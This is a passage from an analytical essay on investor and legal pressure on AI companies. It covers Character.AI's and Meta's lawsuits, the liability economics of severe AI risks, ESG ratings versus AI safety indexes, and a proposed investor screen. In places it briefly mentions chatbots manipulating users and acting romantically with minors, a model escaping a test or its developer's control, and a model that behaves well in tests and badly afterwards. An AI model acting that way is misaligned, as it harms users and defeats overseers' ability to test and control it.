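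| November 2025 | Stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats | More families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry |
| 2026 | Added content filters and stricter age checks | The company had settled five lawsuits, and regulation was tightening |

Lawsuits or scrutiny from regulators preceded every change except the first. The only source for that one is TBPN Digest (2025), a brief summary that may be unreliable. If it is accurate, the one change that a big backer may have prompted lasted a few months at most. Character.AI cited questions from regulators when it announced the ban for under-18s. No public report appears to describe an investor asking for any of these measures.

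The venture investors had little reason to ask, because they had already left. In August 2024, six months after Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued, Google rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology for $2.7 billion. Press reports at the time said the deal bought out the investors at about two and a half times the 2023 price. When the families sued, employees owned most of the company.

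The ban probably cost Character.AI little. The company said that under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors brought in a tenth of that, losing them cost about $6 million a year. A single lawsuit over a death could easily cost more. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the court filings contained no settlement terms or admission of liability.

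Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational problems. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), its court filings describe a business that was failing anyway. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Those two costs averaged about $9.5 million a month, excluding legal fees, which was well above the most the company had ever earned in a month.

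Other AI companies with heavy losses have survived by raising more money. Fear of lawsuits may have kept investors away from Character.AI, although its finances were reason enough. While its cash ran down, the company began showing advertisements and selling in-app purchases, both of which bring in more money when users stay in the app longer. This fits the earlier inference that a shortage of money could make chatbots more manipulative, but the company was also tightening its content filters in the same period.

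Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney bought a license to some of the technology for $20 million. Together the bids come to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. A court must still approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. One venture fund owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

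Attorneys general from 39 states and Washington, D.C., had asked for nine conditions on any sale of Character.ai, but the draft contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The company now says that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Financial failure may therefore leave the same product running under an owner that ethical investors cannot pressure.

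### Meta

Meta has faced much larger claims, mostly over the design of Facebook and Instagram. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. Two years later, 29 states sued the company together, accusing it of deliberately making its platforms addictive to children and hiding the danger.

The first big losses came in March 2026, when juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on consecutive days. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. A judge refused to overturn the award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July. That month a Florida teenager dropped a similar case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids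 second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial.

The states' case ended in August, a week into the trial, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states about $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta also agreed to cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and limit "like" counts.

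Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion. The Los Angeles award equals less than an hour of that profit, and the settlement more than three months.

Meta's shares nevertheless rose about 1% on the day of the settlement. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) attributes the rise to relief that the deal ended the risk of a far larger penalty and left Meta's ad-targeting system intact. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely or even impossible.

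A company's share price can rise on the day of a settlement even if investors had already taken the harm into account. Suppose they had expected a 90% chance that Meta would pay $15 billion and a 10% chance that it would pay $165 billion. The average is $30 billion, so a $17 billion settlement would raise the company's value by $13 billion. The lawsuits could have kept the share price low for months before that. A 1% move is also small enough to be chance.

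The pressure over Meta's chatbots has come mainly from reporters and regulators. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the guidelines' examples of such conversations were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In October it announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, and in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters. The settlement terms that Ortutay describes concern Facebook and Instagram and don't mention chatbots.

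### From a harmed user to a lower share price

A harmed user costs shareholders money only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the product and gets a court or regulator to hold the company responsible. Chatbots make the tracing unusually easy, because the company and often the user have a word-for-word record of the conversation. An investor who cares only about money will then want the company to remove a harmful feature if:

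users harmed × chance that each wins × average payment > profit from the feature

Suppose a feature earns $500 million a year and seriously harms 1,000 users. If 5% of them each win $6 million, as the plaintiff in Los Angeles did, the company pays $300 million and its shareholders are better off keeping the feature. If 10% win, the company pays $600 million and its shareholders are better off removing it. But if the payments come five years after the profits, $600 million is worth about $408 million today at a discount rate of 8%, and keeping the feature is profitable again.

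Even Meta's settlement may have been smaller than the revenue at stake. Harvard researchers estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022. At that rate, the $17 billion payment equals about three and a half years of revenue, and teenagers have used Instagram for more than a decade. The limits on children's use may affect Meta's future conduct more than the payment does, because they apply whether or not the old design was profitable.

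Shareholders who want a change may also lack the votes to get it. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, including the sponsors of child-safety proposals. But he owns roughly 13% of the company, so he bears about $2 billion of the settlement. His control blocks this kind of discipline only if he cares more about growth than about his own losses, or expects Meta to lose fewer lawsuits than other investors expect.

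Lawsuits put less pressure on the owners of small private companies. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose a fund buys a chatbot company for $32 million. The company has an 80% chance of making the fund $40 million and a 20% chance of causing $500 million of harm, which would bankrupt the company and wipe out the fund's investment. The fund gains about $26 million on average, so buying the company and running it this way is in its financial interest. Counting all the harm, the average result is a loss of $68 million.

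A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually acquire a company's assets, including its products, free of old claims. If Character.AI were sold this way, any families with unpaid claims against it would have to share the proceeds with its other creditors.

Garcia's lawyers partly got around this problem by suing Google too, arguing that the founders had developed the underlying technology there. The case settled before a verdict, so it is unknown whether a court would have accepted that argument. If large backers expect courts to hold them responsible, they have a reason to demand safeguards before they pay. Ordinary shareholders face no such risk.

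Lawsuits also bring change late. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats with minors 21 months after Setzer died. Investors who ask for such a change earlier can do some good even if the courts would eventually force it, and they can tell other shareholders that the change will probably save money. As with tobacco, however, the threat of damages seems to have had more effect than any investor's disapproval.

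### Why severe risks are different

The same steps are harder to complete when the harm comes from an advanced model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

| Step | Manipulative chatbot | Severe failure of an advanced model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the victim | Customers suffer harm one at a time, and their families can complain | Many people who never used the model could suffer at once |
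| Tracing the harm | A saved conversation shows what the chatbot wrote | An attacker may have used several models and other sources |
| Establishing liability | Families and states have used ordinary consumer and product law | The developer can blame the attacker, and courts have no close precedent |
| Collecting damages | Large companies can pay the sums awarded so far | The damage could exceed the developer's entire value |
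| Estimating the cost | Investors can use earlier verdicts and settlements | Investors have no earlier catastrophe to learn from |
| Changing the product | The company can prevent the next case | The first case may be the only one |

Even if investors knew the exact risk, a developer's share price would understate the expected damage, because there is a limit to what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, but shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is only $1.5 billion a year.

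Suppose stricter containment would cost $5 billion a year and halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, which makes it well worth the money for society. But it would save the shareholders only $750 million, so a shareholder who cares only about this company's value should oppose it. A universal owner would also count the damage to its other companies and might well support it.

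Insurance can correct this kind of problem for smaller risks. A company that must insure against accidents has to satisfy an insurer, which can inspect its safety measures and charge more if they are poor. But no insurer could cover a $20 trillion loss, since the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total. A policy that paid up to $10 billion would give the insurer a reason to check for accidents of that size, but no reason to care whether a larger accident did $20 billion or $20 trillion of damage.

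### Costs before a catastrophe

Developers may still face large costs from smaller failures long before a catastrophe. A model might break out of a test and damage a customer's systems, or a government might restrict a model with weak safeguards. If the same precautions prevent both small failures and large ones, investors who want to avoid the small ones will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

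The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models in June 2026 support this argument, because a weakness in the safeguards disrupted the company's business without causing any deaths. If the two models had provided a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, each month without them would have cost about $560 million.

Costs like these can justify some safety spending but probably not the most expensive kind. Suppose a developer has a one-in-five chance each year of a three-month shutdown on that scale, and better testing would halve the chance. The testing would save it about $170 million a year on average. That would pay for a large team of testers, but it wouldn't come close to covering the $5 billion containment program above or a delay that loses customers to a rival.

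Developers may also learn the wrong lesson from smaller failures. A company that loses revenue after someone reveals a weakness has a reason to fix it, but also to discourage people from looking for others. And blocking the ways users get around safeguards may do little about a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents when the same carelessness could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. If one in every 1,000 such accidents would turn into a $20 trillion catastrophe, each of the others would carry an extra $20 billion in damages. Investors would then have a strong financial reason to want the stricter containment. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too low would make the penalty ten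 times too low.

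## Ratings and disclosure of AI developers' safety

A screen can reward careful AI developers only if investors can tell them apart from careless ones. ESG ratings are a poor guide to the difference. Specialist assessments of AI developers are better, but they depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

### Why ESG raters disagree

ESG rating agencies score companies for investors, much as credit rating agencies score borrowers, but they agree with one another far less. The correlation between different credit agencies' ratings is about 0.99. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies and found correlations from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The agencies agreed least about governance, where the average was 0.30. Credit agencies all try to predict whether a borrower will fail to pay, whereas ESG agencies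 first have to decide what counts as good conduct.

Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why the agencies disagreed. Differences in measurement, where agencies judged the same category by different evidence, explained 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, where one agency covered a category that another did not, explained 38%. Differences in the weights agencies gave each category explained the remaining 6%.

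Two raters can reach opposite verdicts on an AI company from the same facts. Suppose the founders control the shareholder vote, but an independent trust can block model releases. Outside experts test the company's models, and its data centers run on natural gas. Rater A scores the company poorly because shareholders can't outvote the founders and the data centers burn gas, and it doesn't consider model testing. Rater B ignores energy and scores the company well because the trust can block a release and outside experts test the models.

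| Category | Rater A's score (weight) | Rater B's score (weight) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 2 (50%) | 8 (40%) |
| Energy use | 3 (30%) | Not rated |
| Model testing | Not rated | 9 (40%) |
| Customer privacy | 7 (20%) | 7 (20%) |
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.3 | 8.2 |

A fund relying on Rater A would exclude the company, while one relying on Rater B would buy its shares. If A judged governance by B's test, its overall score for the company would rise from 3.3 to 6.3. Also replacing energy with model testing would raise the score to 8.1, and then adopting B's weights would add only 0.1.

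Disagreement among raters also reduces the reward for reform. Suppose ethical funds would together add $5 billion to the value of a developer they all approved of. The funds are divided equally among those that follow each of six raters, and only two of the raters give credit for outside testing. A developer that starts testing gains about $1.7 billion, so it has no financial reason to start if testing costs $2 billion.

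ESG ratings contain some information. In *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022) used each agency's ratings to correct for errors in the others', and the estimated link between ESG performance and stock returns typically doubled. The agencies must have been measuring something in common, but it may have had little to do with the conduct that investors in AI developers care about.

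### How ESG raters treat AI companies

The index company MSCI gave SpaceX its lowest ESG rating, CCC, on June 11, 2026, the day before SpaceX's public offering (Shin, *SpaceX received lowest ESG rating ahead of IPO*, 2026). SpaceX scored 1 out of 10 for controversies and 3.2 for governance, and its shares fell almost 6% in early trading on June 22, after the press reported the rating (Tolomia, *SpaceX stock sinks after receiving the lowest possible ESG rating*, 2026).

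By then SpaceX had already raised its money. Investors were also weighing reports of a $20 billion bond sale, which may explain part of the fall in its share price. ESG Post's *SpaceX shares slide after MSCI assigns lowest ESG rating* adds that index companies were hurrying to include the shares in major benchmarks, which would lead index funds to buy billions of dollars' worth regardless of the rating.

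Sustainalytics, Morningstar's ratings arm, rated Anthropic as high ESG risk. Lupu (2026) reported the rating in *Sustainalytics* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that investors saw ESG risks in the company's business model and finances. Yet four months earlier, a panel of AI experts had ranked Anthropic first for safety among nine developers.

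Both judgments could be right, because they are about different things. Sustainalytics and MSCI mainly assess how far ESG problems threaten a company's own value, while the experts judged how well developers protect everyone else. If a company worth $1.5 trillion risks causing $20 trillion in damage, a rating of the threat to shareholders will understate that risk because, as in the discussion of lawsuits above, shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. MSCI defends its process as "transparent and rules based", but that doesn't help an investor who wants to know how well a developer protects the public.

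MSCI has also found that companies with higher ratings tend to have a lower cost of capital, according to Eco-Business' *SpaceX’s rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores*. This doesn't show that better ratings make capital cheaper, because large, stable companies can afford bigger sustainability departments and would borrow cheaply anyway.

### Grading developers on safety

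The best-known assessment specific to AI is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, released in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities, protection of whistleblowers and military use. They drew on public documents up to June 3 and on a survey that five of the nine developers answered.

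Seven outside experts then gave each developer a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six results to get an overall score.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, looked more narrowly at developers' policies for handling catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy earned 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. The median total score was 18%.

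| Developer | AI Safety Index, overall | Existential safety | Current harms | SaferAI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D− | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | Not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | 16% |
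| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | Not scored |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not scored |

For the five developers in both assessments, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.87, much higher than the average between ESG ratings. But five companies is a small sample, and the two assessments aren't fully independent because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for one of its six areas. The scores also differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to Meta's firmer written commitments, whereas other assessments also count research and test reports.

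The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the experts agreed. Two As and two Fs would produce the same average as four Cs. The written comments show at least some disagreement about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some experts saw little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

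Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score, so outsiders can dispute the scores. However, SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The institute's experts complained that the new version had turned a promise to pause into a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

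Developers have objected more to the standard than to particular facts. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalizes open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. Customers can also remove controls from open models, so investors would have to decide which ability matters more. Axios also pointed out that several of the experts are prominent critics of advanced AI. That could make the grades harsher overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI.

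After the previous edition, OpenAI told The Independent that it rigorously tests its models, and Google pointed to its written safety framework. Neither company challenged a specific grade in the replies quoted there.

Neither assessment provides much information about manipulative products. The institute's "current harms" area relies largely on standard tests of models, and the institute concedes that these miss many real harms, including self-harm by users. None of the nine developers is mainly a companion chatbot company. An investor concerned about chatbots' effects on teenagers would need a separate measure.

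### Better grades for publishing more

A developer could raise its index grade without making any model safer. xAI received a D for information sharing, one of the index's six areas. If answering the institute's survey, joining a voluntary reporting scheme and publishing fuller documents raised that grade to a B−, matching OpenAI and Google DeepMind, xAI's overall score would rise from 0.65 to about 0.93 and its F would become a D−. Polluters that lost bank loans improved their MSCI ratings in a similar way.

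The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume that companies' reports are truthful, though they may not be complete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. SaferAI's method has the same weakness. It gave xAI's policy credit for promising to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

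Disclosing more still has some value, because a detailed claim is easier to disprove than a vague one. But disclosure seems to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers each year on how much they reveal, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to new questions and the addition of secretive companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

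### A proposal for standard disclosures

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, propose that developers disclose facts about their models in a standard form, with less required of smaller companies. The disclosures would include the sources of training data, energy use, the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards, and quarterly spending on computing for safety work. Auditors could verify the disclosures. Insurers could use them to set premiums, large customers to set conditions for buying, and investors to compare companies.

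Standard figures would reduce disagreement over measurement, the largest source of conflict between ESG ratings. But Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing the ratings themselves, because companies would learn to manipulate a fixed and imperfect measure. A developer could easily inflate its safety spending, for example, by counting the computing it uses to make a chatbot polite, since the same training also teaches the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Standardizing the raw facts and letting raters judge them would avoid part of this problem.

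Moreira Tomei and colleagues also estimate how much money better information could move. Hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and American pension funds manage about $33 trillion. If 1% of that were used to encourage responsible AI, it would be $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. They acknowledge that the two sums aren't comparable.

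The $330 billion is already invested, and most of it would change hands in the secondary market without reaching any developer. If the funds spent all of it on shares in careful AI companies with a combined value of $20 trillion, they would buy about 1.65% of the shares, and the single-stock studies described earlier suggest that prices would rise by about the same percentage. A developer that then sold $90 billion of new shares, about as much as Anthropic did in November, would receive an extra $1.5 billion, which is less than half a percent of the $330 billion.

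The effect would be larger if the funds concentrated on one or two developers, but few could put so much money into a single company. An extra $1.5 billion could still pay for a lot of testing, but the developer wouldn't have to spend it that way unless the investors had made their purchase conditional on it.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues' main example of investor influence is BP. They credit investors' scrutiny after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill with moving the company to spend $5 billion a year on cleaner energy. But BP has since abandoned its planned cuts in oil and gas output, under pressure from other investors.

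### Where better data could come from

Governments have begun to require or negotiate disclosures that investors could use to screen AI developers, but much of the information will go to officials and company boards.

| Source | Dates | What investors receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American securities filings | SpaceX since June 2026, Anthropic since November 2026, OpenAI once it lists | Everything filed publicly, in the company's own words |
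| White House agreement | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards due by January 31, 2027 | No promised access to the auditors' reports |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Some summaries, and news of penalties |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers' safety policies |

A listed company risks lawsuits if it misleads investors, so its filings deserve more trust than a blog post. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes wanted Anthropic's prospectus to cover serious safety incidents, testing and whether stronger safeguards could delay products. But companies mainly have to disclose what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. If a model escaped from a test and did $20 million of damage, Anthropic could argue that this was immaterial because it earns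 that much revenue in less than three hours, even though the escape might be the best available warning of a catastrophe.

The White House agreement described earlier covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which also agreed to form internal safety teams, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The coming minimum standards concern internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its policy requires, even if the policy requires too little. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors' reports are meant for the companies' boards. Investors could ask for a short public statement from each auditor, like the opinion that accompanies a company's accounts.

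The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to its AI Office. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the office their safety policies. The European Commission can now evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Investors see little of the underlying evidence, because the code requires public summaries only where these help people assess or reduce the risks.

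California requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including those for models used only inside the company. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The law may also encourage vague policies, because a developer can't easily violate a promise that it "may consider" a pause.

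### A specimen screen

A fund could combine these sources into a conditional screen with four criteria, the first three on severe risks and the fourth on manipulative products.

| Criterion | Evidence | How a developer could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outside organization with no stake in the developer tests every major model before wide use inside the company, and publishes its findings | The tester's report, contract and fees | Choose a lenient tester, supply a weaker version of the model, or call a new model a minor update |
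| The developer publishes measurable danger limits and names a body, independent of its executives, that must stop work when a model exceeds one | The policy, a record of every change to it, and an auditor's statement | Set the limits too high, or loosen them shortly before a release |
| The developer publishes a summary of every serious incident within 60 days of reporting it to a government | An auditor's comparison of the public and confidential reports | Classify incidents as minor, or stop looking for them |
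| Chatbots built on the developer's models don't plead with users to stay or act as romantic partners to minors | Conversations that outside testers hold from unannounced accounts | Detect the test accounts, or switch to subtler manipulation |

The fourth criterion covers chatbots that other companies build on the developer's models, so a developer couldn't meet it by selling a companion chatbot while continuing to supply its model. Protected channels for whistleblowers would make cheating on the other three criteria riskier. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

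Probably no leading developer would have passed the first two criteria that month. The institute's experts found almost no truly independent review of safety tests, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of wide use inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to pause. The fund could keep the second criterion achievable by accepting a limit that takes effect only when named rivals adopt the same one.

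Demanding criteria can be realistic. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, compared with Anthropic's overall score of 34%. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that developers' policies already share, so the screen would mostly require firmer versions of promises developers already make.

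The fund should judge the two kinds of conduct separately. It could hold half its normal stake in a developer that meets only the first three criteria or only the fourth, and a full stake in one that meets all four. This would still penalize a developer with excellent containment for selling manipulative chatbots.

An outside panel, similar to the Norwegian fund's ethics council, would decide whether a developer had met the criteria. The fund would readmit an excluded developer after it had met them for 12 months. That period would have to include at least one major release, because developers are most tempted to skip tests when a product is nearly ready. The fund would announce in advance how much it would buy and complete the purchase within 30 days of the panel's decision.

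A developer could behave well for a year, sell its shares and then relapse. When the fund buys new shares directly from the company, it could pay in two installments a year apart and cancel the second if the developer no longer meets the criteria.
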